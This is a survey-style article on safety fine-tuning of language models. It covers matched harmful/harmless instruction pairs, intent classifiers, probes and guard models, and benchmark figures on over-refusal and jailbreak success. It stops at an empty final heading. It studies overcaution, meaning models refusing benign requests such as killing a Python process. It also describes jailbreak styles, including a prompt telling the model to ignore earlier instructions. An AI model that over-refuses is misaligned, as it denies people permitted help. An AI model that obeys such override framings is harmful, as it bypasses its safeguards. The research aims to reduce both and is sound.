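# Matched Instruction Pairs and Intent Classifiers in the Safety Training of Language Models

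## What are matched instruction pairs and intent classifiers?

Matched instruction pairs and intent classifiers are two tools for teaching a language model which requests to refuse. A matched pair is two instructions with similar wording and structure, one harmful, which the model should refuse, and one harmless, which it should answer. Many training methods use these pairs so that the model cannot tell the requests apart by surface features alone. An intent classifier is a trained model that scores how likely an instruction is to be malicious. A newer proposal replaces the pairs with a classifier's score as the training signal.

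The literature does not always distinguish "malicious" from "harmful". Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, reserve "malign" for requests with harmful intent and "harmful" for outputs that comply with them. The distinction matters because a malign instruction often produces no harm, since the model refuses it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) labels each prompt by whether it is malicious, and each combination of prompt and model by whether the response complied with a malicious intent. The same prompt can therefore count as safe with one model and unsafe with another.

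### Safety fine-tuning and unlearning

A language model learns first from a large amount of text, some of it dangerous, and then from examples of instructions with suitable responses. Safety fine-tuning adds harmful instructions to those examples, each with a refusal for the model to imitate. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 such examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred were enough to make Meta's LLaMA model substantially safer. With too many, the model began to refuse safe questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled unsafe ones.

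Developers also train for behaviours other than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from judging the user's intent to judging the model's output for GPT-5. The training reward multiplies a safety score for the response by a helpfulness score, so a partial, high-level answer can score higher than a bare refusal. The model still refuses users who state a clear intent to do harm.

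Unlearning aims instead to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or at least to stop the model from expressing it. The developer supplies a forget set covering the knowledge to remove and a retain set covering what to keep. In one of Easley and Farquhar's experiments, the forget set concerns cybersecurity and the retain set concerns general computing. A common baseline, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if the model does badly on questions about the forget set and as well as before on everything else.

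### The two-term loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the loss for safety fine-tuning as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j; \theta)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful query (a malign instruction) and $y_r$ is its refusal, $x_b$ is a benign query and $y_a$ is its answer, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The function $\ell$ measures the error on a single example. In plain supervised fine-tuning, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target response, so it is large when that probability is low.

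The coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. At $\alpha = 1$ the benign examples drop out, so the loss does not penalize a model for refusing everything. The model is not trained to refuse at all when $\alpha = 0$. A larger $\alpha$ tends to make the model more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusal training, but less reliable on general tasks. The formula as written sums the examples instead of averaging them, so a larger benign set also has more weight. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) sets $\alpha$ to 0.2.

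Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training queries to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused under 4% of these harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning with $\alpha = 1$, it refused all of them, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ it refused 71%.

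### Three kinds of pair

A **matched pair** is a harmful instruction and a harmless one that should get different responses. The standard example comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for needless refusals, and pairs "kill a person" with "kill a Python process". Killing a process means stopping a running program, so a model that refuses to explain how has reacted to the word "kill" without accounting for its object. Xue and colleagues' two filing-cabinet requests are also a matched pair.

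An **invariance pair** holds two versions of an instruction that differ in wording or framing but should get the same response. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) pair a plain request for a phishing script, which the model refuses, with a request for a film scene in which a scammer persuades a victim to reveal banking details. The model should refuse both, and training pushes its response to the film request towards its response to the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) calls the two versions the clean prompt and the wrapped prompt, and uses the model's own response to the clean prompt as the target for both.

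A **preference pair** consists of a single prompt and two responses, one that the developer prefers and one that the developer rejects. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the safety version, in which the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one contains prohibited content. Direct preference optimization, the usual method for training on such data, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a reference copy of the model as the baseline. A preference pair by itself doesn't show the model where the boundary between malign and benign requests lies, because it doesn't include a similar request that the model should answer.

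Papers call all three "contrastive". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "contrastive refinement" for training a model to separate toxic prompts from ones that only look toxic. Han and colleagues use "contrastive input pairs" for invariance pairs. *DT-Guard* (2026) uses "contrastive rollout pairs" for correct and incorrect outputs for the same input, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses "contrastiveness" for the gap between a preferred and a rejected response.

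The labels "benign" and "malign" can be misleading in the same way. When Easley and Farquhar train against jailbreaks, the benign member of their pair is a harmful request that the model already refuses, such as a request for help with building a bomb. The malign member is a similar request with a jailbreak that gets past the refusal. The model should refuse both, so this is an invariance pair despite its labels. Easley and Farquhar call their training target "counterfactual", meaning that the model should respond to the malign member as it would have responded to the benign one.

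### Classifiers, probes and guard models

An intent classifier takes an instruction, either as text or as the activations it produces inside a language model, and returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the instruction is more likely to be malign. The developer picks a threshold to turn the score into a decision. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for models that work in Bangla. The guard refuses any prompt whose unsafe score reaches 0.43, or 0.35 in uses where catching more unsafe prompts matters most. Some classifiers return categories as well as or instead of a score. OpenAI's classifier for evaluating safe-completions sorts prompts into benign, dual-use (legitimate on its face but open to misuse) and malicious. OpenAI's researchers concede that intent "can be relatively subjective", and give "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example. They also concede that their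 classifier errs towards suspicion.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false negative is a malign instruction that passes, and a false positive is a benign instruction that the classifier flags. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines a rate for each side. With $f(x) = 1$ for "block" and $f(x) = 0$ for "pass", and with $y = 1$ for malicious inputs and $y = 0$ for benign ones,

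$$R = \Pr(f(x)=0 \mid y=1), \qquad U = \Pr(f(x)=0 \mid y=0).$$

$R$ is the missed-attack rate and $U$ is the benign pass rate, so the false-positive rate is $1 - U$. Raising the threshold lets through more benign instructions, but also more malign ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share of jailbreaks one classifier detected from 71.2% to 59.5%.

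How much a given error rate matters depends on how rare malign traffic is. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models. In judging final responses, the most balanced model missed 10.60% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.76% of the safe ones. If one response in a hundred were unsafe, then out of 10,000 responses this model would catch about 89 unsafe ones and flag about 1,460 safe ones, so roughly one flag in seventeen would be right. The ratio would probably be better on ordinary traffic, which is likely easier to judge than a benchmark, but false alarms can outnumber correct flags when unsafe responses are rare, which is why developers care so much about low false-positive rates.

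Classifiers also differ in what they read. A **probe** is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) sets out a simple one step by step. The developer runs each labelled instruction through a frozen model and records a vector of hidden features $\mathbf{h}$, which is the model's representation of the instruction. After rescaling the features to a common range, the probe computes

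$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. Other designs keep the recipe and change the last step: *False Sense of Security* (2025) fits a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best divides malicious from benign representations. Probes cost very little to run, because the language model has to compute the activations anyway. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), citing earlier work, puts the compute at about a millionth of what a separate monitoring model needs.

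That separate monitor is a **guard model**, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. A guard model needs no access to the internals of the model it protects. It can judge the prompt alone or the prompt and response together. Judging both lets it distinguish a harmful request that the model refused from one that it fulfilled.

Probes and guard models usually screen traffic after deployment. In the partial-generation monitor of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety*, for instance, a classifier checks the response at several points, and the user receives the whole text only if no check raises an alarm. This screening does not change the language model, so a wrong score affects only one exchange. A classifier can also be used during training to set a classifier-defined target. Its score then enters the training of the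 language model as a loss, a reward or a label, and each update moves the model's parameters to improve that score. Easley and Farquhar use such a target for unlearning, where a frozen classifier on the model's activations replaces the missing benign partner. The developer can discard the classifier after training, but its judgements, including the mistaken ones, will have influenced how the model treats every later request.

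### Measures of safety and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that get a harmful response. To measure it, Xue and colleagues look for stock refusal phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot", and count any response without one as a successful attack. Han and colleagues instead have another language model grade each response with a published scoring template, StrongREJECT. Rates from the two methods are not directly comparable, because keyword counting will score a rambling, useless reply as a successful attack.

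A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also report how often a model refuses benign prompts. They use dedicated tests for over-refusal, which occurs when a model refuses a benign request, usually because it resembles a malicious one.

XSTest, the older of the two main tests, contains 250 safe prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with a harmless second meaning, figures of speech, and violent acts in a safe context such as a video game. To expose models that comply with everything, they also wrote 200 contrasting unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. In the original study, human annotators sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal, and partial refusal, which covers responses that refuse and then answer anyway. Meta's Llama 2, with its original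 system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B could properly answer nearly all of the test's 250 safe prompts. The paper's own benchmark is far larger, with about 80,000 safe prompts in ten categories and 600 toxic ones as a check. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote toxic requests and rewrote each into five prompts that should be safe but look suspicious. Three other language models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several of the largest or newest models refused. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89.

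Some of the automatic labels are wrong. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. The share is plausibly higher in the hard subset, because selecting prompts that strong models refuse also selects some that should be refused.

Newer tests follow the XSTest pattern. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) contains 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. One safe prompt asks how to "strangle" a tangle of Christmas lights, and the contrasting unsafe prompt is about strangling a person. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partially refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. The paper also introduces a separate benchmark for conversations, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario but often unsafe outside it, which is a case that single-sentence tests cannot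 include.

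## Why match harmful and benign instructions in form?

The harmful and harmless examples in a training set often come from different sources, so they differ in more than harm. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, took their harmful examples from a collection of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions. Two such sets can differ in length, tone, topic and sentence type, and a model can use any of these differences to tell them apart. A **shortcut** is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a request harmful. A model that relies on a shortcut will refuse harmless requests that have the feature, and may answer harmful requests that lack it. Matching is meant to prevent this by giving the harmless examples the same surface features as the harmful ones, so that those features no longer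 predict the label.

### The shortcut argument

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 harmful how-to requests, such as "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?", and 100 harmless trivia questions, such as "What is the capital of Peru?". The developer wants the model to learn the rule "refuse harmful requests", but the rule "refuse every how-to request" also gets all 200 examples right, so nothing in the data favours the intended rule. The how-to rule may well be easier to learn, because the model can apply it using only the first three words of the request.

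Now suppose the developer adds 100 harmless how-to requests, such as "How do I pick my own lock?". The how-to rule wrongly refuses all of them, so it is right on 200 of 300 examples, or 67%. The intended rule is still right on all 300. Training reduces the model's error, so it now pushes the model away from the how-to rule.

The strength of that push depends on how many of the harmless examples are how-to requests. With only ten of them, the shortcut would be right on 200 examples out of 210, or 95%. Adding more trivia also makes the shortcut more accurate. With 10,000 trivia questions instead of 100, and the original 100 harmless how-to requests, it would be right 99% of the time. A large set of ordinary instructions can therefore discourage a shortcut less than a small set that resembles the harmful requests.

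Matching can also create a new shortcut. If every harmless how-to request contained the word "own" and no harmful one did, the rule "refuse how-to requests unless they contain 'own'" would be right on all 300 examples. The harmless partners therefore have to resemble the harmful requests but vary in what makes them harmless.

### The same argument for representations

Shortcuts affect a model's internal activations as well as its responses. A common way to find a "harm direction" in a model is to average its representations of harmful instructions, average its representations of harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. As a simplification, suppose that each representation is a sum of separate parts:

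$$\mathbf{h}(x) = \mathbf{c} + a(x)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} + b(x)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{form}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is 1 for a harmful instruction and 0 for a harmless one, while $b(x)$ is 1 for a how-to request and 0 for anything else. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ is common to all instructions, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(x)$ covers everything else about the instruction. If $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ has the same average in both groups, the difference between the averages is

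$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{benign}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} + \left(\bar{b}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{b}_{\text{benign}}\right)\mathbf{v}_{\text{form}}.$$

If the harmful examples are all how-to requests and the harmless ones are all trivia questions, the bracket equals 1 and the difference is $\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{form}}$. A probe that used this direction would give harmless how-to requests higher scores because of their form. If half of the harmless examples are how-to requests, the form part shrinks to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{v}_{\text{form}}$. If all of them are, it cancels, leaving only $\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}}$.

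For one known feature, such as being a how-to request, the developer could get this result without pairing by balancing the two groups. Pairing also cancels features the developer hasn't thought of, as long as both members of each pair share them. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because a real model may not represent harm and form as separate parts that add up.

In an exploratory post, Maruyama and Pace built such a direction from harmful prompts and unmatched Alpaca prompts. They found that it separated the two kinds well even in a nearly untrained model, but in that model it did much worse on harmless prompts that kept the structure of harmful ones.

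### Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data

Matching is much older than refusal training. Linguists use "minimal pairs", such as "pat" and "bat", to show that changing one sound can change a word's meaning. Researchers in language processing adapted the idea when they found that their classifiers scored well on standard tests by using shortcuts.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) created training data by asking crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the description of a scene from a sports film, and raised the film's rating from 3 stars to 8. Training data that includes such rewrites is called counterfactually augmented, because each rewrite shows how the text would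 have read if its label had been different.

A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews correctly labeled 80% of other original reviews but only 51% of rewritten ones, about the same as guessing. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. A classifier trained on both the originals and the rewrites correctly labeled 83.7% of original reviews and 87.3% of rewritten ones. The workers had no reason to change "romantic" or "horror", which indicate a film's genre, so in the combined data these words appeared with both labels and stopped predicting either. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the improvement on rewritten reviews, since a classifier trained on the same total number of reviews, all of them originals, correctly labeled 85.1% of original reviews but only 54.3% of rewritten ones.

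Both the originals and the rewrites were necessary. A classifier trained on the rewrites alone scored 91.2% on other rewrites but 58.3% on originals, so it had learned shortcuts of its own. Training on both also helped with most other kinds of text. It raised the score of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews. BERT's score had also dropped much less than the linear classifier's between original and rewritten film reviews, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Pretraining may make a model less dependent on the shortcuts in a small training set.

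Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use small edits for testing instead. They start from systematic gaps, their term for combinations of features that a dataset lacks. Their example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a popular dataset for this task, the words "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in examples of entailment. A classifier can exploit this without understanding either sentence, and the usual test won't reveal it because the test examples have the same gap as the training examples.

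To build a contrast set, an expert makes small edits to a test example, most of which change the correct answer. The classifier passes only if it gets the original and all the variants right. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each edit. The scores of strong models fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. On one dataset, which asks whether a sentence is true of two images, the model was right on 76.4% of the original examples but got every item right in only 30.1% of the contrast sets. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the models' scores did not fall simply because the edited examples were much harder.

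Contrast sets can reveal a shortcut but can't show that a model has none, because nobody can write every variant of an example. XSTest has the same limit. Gardner and colleagues also kept their contrast sets out of the training data because they thought training on similar edits could give a model new simple rules to exploit.

### Why augmentation sometimes fails

Later experiments supported that concern. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained the language model RoBERTa on 8,300 inference examples, made up of 1,700 originals and the edited versions that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They compared it with the same model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On a dataset drawn from other kinds of text, the model trained on the augmented data did no better than the one trained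 on ordinary data, although it did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. One likely reason is that minimal edits, though they isolate a feature well, repeat most of the original's words and so teach the model less about the variety of language. The augmented set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identify a more basic problem, using a simple linear model. Each example has robust features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change. If an edit changes all the robust features and leaves the spurious ones alone, training on the combined data gives the spurious features a weight of zero, as it should. But suppose there are two groups of robust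 features, $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$, and the edit changes only the first:

$$(x_{r1},\, x_{r2},\, x_s),\; y \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x'_{r1},\, x_{r2},\, x_s),\; -y$$

Each edit flips the label but leaves the spurious features $x_s$ and the unedited features $x_{r2}$ unchanged, even though $x_{r2}$ also helps determine the label. Both now occur equally often with each label, so training gives both a weight of zero, as if $x_{r2}$ were a shortcut too. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry a small enough part of the real signal, the model does worse than it would have done with no edits.

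The same could happen in refusal training. Suppose a developer made every harmless partner by changing only the object of the verb, as in "kill a person" and "kill a Python process". Any stated purpose would be the same in both requests in a pair, so the model would learn to ignore it. It could then miss a request whose purpose is the only sign of harm.

Joshi and He found the effect in real data too. They sorted the edits by type and trained on 700 originals with 700 edits of one type, using 1,400 ordinary examples as the baseline. Training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation. When they kept the number of examples fixed and increased the number of edit types, accuracy on other kinds of text rose. This suggests that the variety of edits matters at least as much as their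 number.

Edits can also strengthen a shortcut that is already in the data. Adding "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Negation words in SNLI already appeared mostly in contradictions, and the association was stronger in the augmented data. On a test where negation is misleading, models scored 57.5% when trained on ordinary data and 49.6% when trained on augmented data. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness.

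Matching could still help refusal training despite these results, because the baseline is different. The ordinary examples in the inference experiments came from a single dataset, in which people had written hypotheses of all three kinds for the same premises, so a model could already learn a good deal from them about what separates the labels. In refusal training, the alternative to matched data is often a harmless set from an unrelated source, which makes form and harm much harder to tell apart. There is more for matching to correct in that case, but the edits still need to be varied.

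### Over-refusal and the amount of safety data

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) was an early demonstration that a model can over-refuse when the harmless examples in its training data don't resemble the harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues found that over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples. With 2,000 of them, the model gave an overcautious response to more than half of the 50 harmless prompts in an early version of XSTest. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts like those in XSTest, but they did not test this by adding some.

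The usual measures of quality did not reveal the problem. The model scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, when trained without safety examples and 77.1% when trained with 2,000. Few questions in such tests resemble harmful requests, so a model that refuses whatever looks dangerous can still score well.

The form of the harmful examples also had an effect. The safety examples were originally questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and the researchers rewrote them as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions did. Apparently, they had learned to refuse partly based on the question form. A shortcut like this can make a model less safe as well as less useful, and matching harmful examples with harmless ones doesn't help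 if all the harmful examples have the same form.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues tested the shortcut argument on refusal training. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request once the harmful content is removed. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Training a model to refuse this request can also teach it to associate refusal with harmless parts of the request, such as making a video, endorsing a product, and the ordinary opening "Can you help me".

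Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, and these rewrites are the triggers. GPT-4o first listed the harmless events in each request, and the rewrite had to keep all of them. As a check, the researchers sent each rewrite back to GPT-4o and, if it did not answer, repeated the extraction with a different random seed. They acknowledge that this procedure can miss subtle harmful intent or remove too much context.

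They then had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger at three levels of similarity to the original. A level 1 rewrite keeps every entity, event and action but may use different words. A level 2 rewrite may drop one of these elements, and a level 3 rewrite may drop any number of them. At level 3, the trigger about legally opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents became a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely in an office.

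After fine-tuning with $\alpha = 0.2$, Llama3-Uncensored, the version of Llama 3 without earlier safety training, refused 71% of both the triggers and the level 1 rewrites. It refused 64% at level 2 and 45% at level 3, compared with 2% to 3% before fine-tuning. Dropping content reduced refusals far more than rewording, which had almost no effect, so the model seems to have linked refusal to the things and actions in a request more than to the exact words. Refusal had also spread well beyond the specific triggers, since 45% is a high rate for prompts that have little in common with them.

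The model's activations fit this account. In a version of Llama 2 trained only on refusals, Xue and colleagues measured how similar ordinary chat requests were to their nearest triggers. The requests the model refused were more similar to the triggers than the ones it answered were. This correlation doesn't establish that the similarity caused the refusals.

If triggers cause over-refusal, training the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues therefore used the triggers as the harmless half of the training data. This gave them 248 matched examples, which they compared with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. The results for Llama3-Uncensored were as follows.

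| Test | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Koala (ordinary chat requests) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
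| **Attack success rate** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Training on the matched data led to far fewer needless refusals than training on Alpaca, with about a ninetieth as many harmless examples. The model trained on matched data also complied with more harmful requests, so a developer who cared only about attacks would choose Alpaca. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, attack success fell from 85.7% before training to 8.0% with matched data and 1.4% with Alpaca.

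In Xue and colleagues' results, Llama3-Uncensored refused more harmless prompts after matched training than before it on all five tests, and the rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts more than tripled. This contradicts their claim that the method brings refusals below the level before training. Matching prevented much of the over-refusal that training with Alpaca caused, but far from all of it.

The researchers suggest that the results for maths and database queries arise because words such as "inject" and "drop" are suspicious in a safety context but harmless in a technical one. That might explain the database queries, but school maths problems contain few such words, and the model trained with Alpaca still refused 96% of them. Perhaps it had learned to answer only requests like Alpaca's and refuse everything else. Matched data would remove this shortcut too, because the harmless examples would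 no longer have a style of their own. However, when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward instead of training the model to imitate refusals, the model trained with Alpaca refused none of the maths problems.

Matched data had a more consistent advantage on prompts that look harmful. With reinforcement learning, the refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts was 98.5% with Alpaca and 57.1% with matched data. When Llama 2 was trained to refuse even after it had begun to comply, the rates were 99.9% and 55.3%. Matched data reduced safety more with reinforcement learning, where attack success on SORRY-Bench was 8.2% with Alpaca and 25.3% with matched data.

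All of these figures depend on a search for stock refusal phrases, which makes the loss in safety hard to judge. If a user asks how to break into a filing cabinet and the model explains how to open one legally, the reply is harmless, but the method counts it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. A model trained to answer harmless versions of harmful requests might give more replies of this kind. The search can also miss refusals that use unusual words, so the refusal rates are uncertain too.

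The comparison with Alpaca changes both the source and the number of the harmless examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance. A further experiment varied the resemblance by using the level 2 or level 3 rewrites as the harmless training data. Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% with the original triggers to 54.6% with level 2 and 60.3% with level 3, which is slightly higher than with Alpaca. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. Dropping a single element from each example lost most of the benefit of matching, so a developer who wants that benefit needs harmless examples that stay very close to the harmful requests.

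## How does fine-tuning on matched pairs change a model?

Fine-tuning can change a model at several points between the instruction and the response. The simplest methods choose the training examples carefully, then train the model in the usual way to imitate a target response. Other methods act on the model's internal activations. They may separate the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, disrupt the activations behind a harmful response, or change how the model represents the instruction. These methods use pairs to different degrees, and some use only a harmful set and a harmless set.

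### WildJailbreak

Developers who train a model against jailbreaks have to account for harmless requests that look harmful. These requests can contain dangerous-looking words or have the elaborate style of a jailbreak, with role play, invented settings or claims that the usual rules don't apply. WildJailbreak, a public training set described in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), covers both. It contains 262,000 prompts with responses, including all four combinations of plain or adversarial wording with harmful or harmless content.

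GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 plain harmful requests and about 50,000 plain harmless ones that share keywords with the harmful ones or touch on sensitive topics. One harmless prompt asks how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi. To make adversarial prompts, the researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and had language models rewrite the plain prompts using several tactics at a time. This produced about 83,000 harmful and 79,000 harmless adversarial prompts. One of the harmless ones asks in coded language why left-handed people might face bias in some fields, and tells the model that it need not follow its earlier instructions.

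The four cells contain both kinds of relation between prompts. Each adversarial harmful prompt has the same target response as the plain request it came from, so the two form an invariance pair. The harmful and harmless prompts match only as groups, because GPT-4 did not write each harmless prompt by editing a particular harmful one.

To find out what each cell contributes, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. In the table, "plain attacks" are direct harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. "New jailbreaks" are held-out prompts made the same way as the training data, and "older jailbreaks" are templates that people wrote and shared online.

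| Safety data | Plain attacks that succeed | New jailbreaks that succeed | Older jailbreaks that succeed | XSTest safe prompts refused | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
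| Adversarial harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| All harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four cells | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests taught the model to refuse them, but more than half of the new jailbreaks still succeeded. Training on adversarial harmful requests stopped nearly all of the new jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts written in the same style, as expected from the shortcut argument. Every jailbreak-style prompt in that training set was harmful, so the model could identify the harmful prompts by style alone.

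Adding the adversarial harmless prompts reduced those needless refusals from 54.8% to 2.8%, while the success rate of new jailbreaks rose only from 1.0% to 2.5%. Adding the plain harmless prompts had a smaller effect, reducing refusals on XSTest from 10.4% to 6.4%. The model refused fewer of these prompts to begin with, perhaps because the 300,000 general examples already included many plain requests that it should answer.

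Adding harmless adversarial prompts also made the model safer against jailbreaks from other sources. The success rate of the older templates fell from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though the added examples contained nothing for the model to refuse. The likely reason, also suggested by Bianchi and colleagues' results with questions and instructions, is that a model that relies on a prompt's form can miss a harmful request in a different form. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

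### Why refusals spread

WildJailbreak changes the examples and leaves the training method alone. Lu and colleagues ask why ordinary training on refusals affects harmless prompts at all, and their answer concerns the gradients of the two kinds of prompt. A gradient is the list of changes to the parameters that would most quickly increase some quantity. Here, let $s(x)$ be the log-probability that the model refuses prompt $x$. One training step on a harmful prompt $x$ moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ along the gradient of $s(x)$. To a first approximation, this changes the refusal of another prompt $x'$ by

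$$\Delta s(x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta s(x')^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta s(x).$$

The product on the right is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is large and positive, training the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$.

In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the gradient of a prompt's score is $(3, 1)$ for a harmful prompt, $(3, -1)$ for a harmless prompt that resembles it, and $(0, 1)$ for a trivia question. The inner product of the harmful prompt's gradient with itself is 10, with the similar prompt's gradient 8, and with the trivia question's gradient 1. A step along the harmful prompt's gradient that raises its score by 10 units therefore raises the similar prompt's score by 8 and the trivia question's by only 1.

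Lu and colleagues measured a matrix version of this quantity for the first word-piece of the response, because the first piece largely determines whether the model refuses. They compared 25 harmful prompts and 25 "seemingly toxic" harmless ones, all from XSTest, with 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. The similarity between the harmful and seemingly toxic prompts was high before safety training and stayed roughly constant throughout. Ordinary training therefore raises refusals for both groups but does little to separate them. It also raised refusals of ordinary prompts for a time. In a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

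### Contrastive refinement

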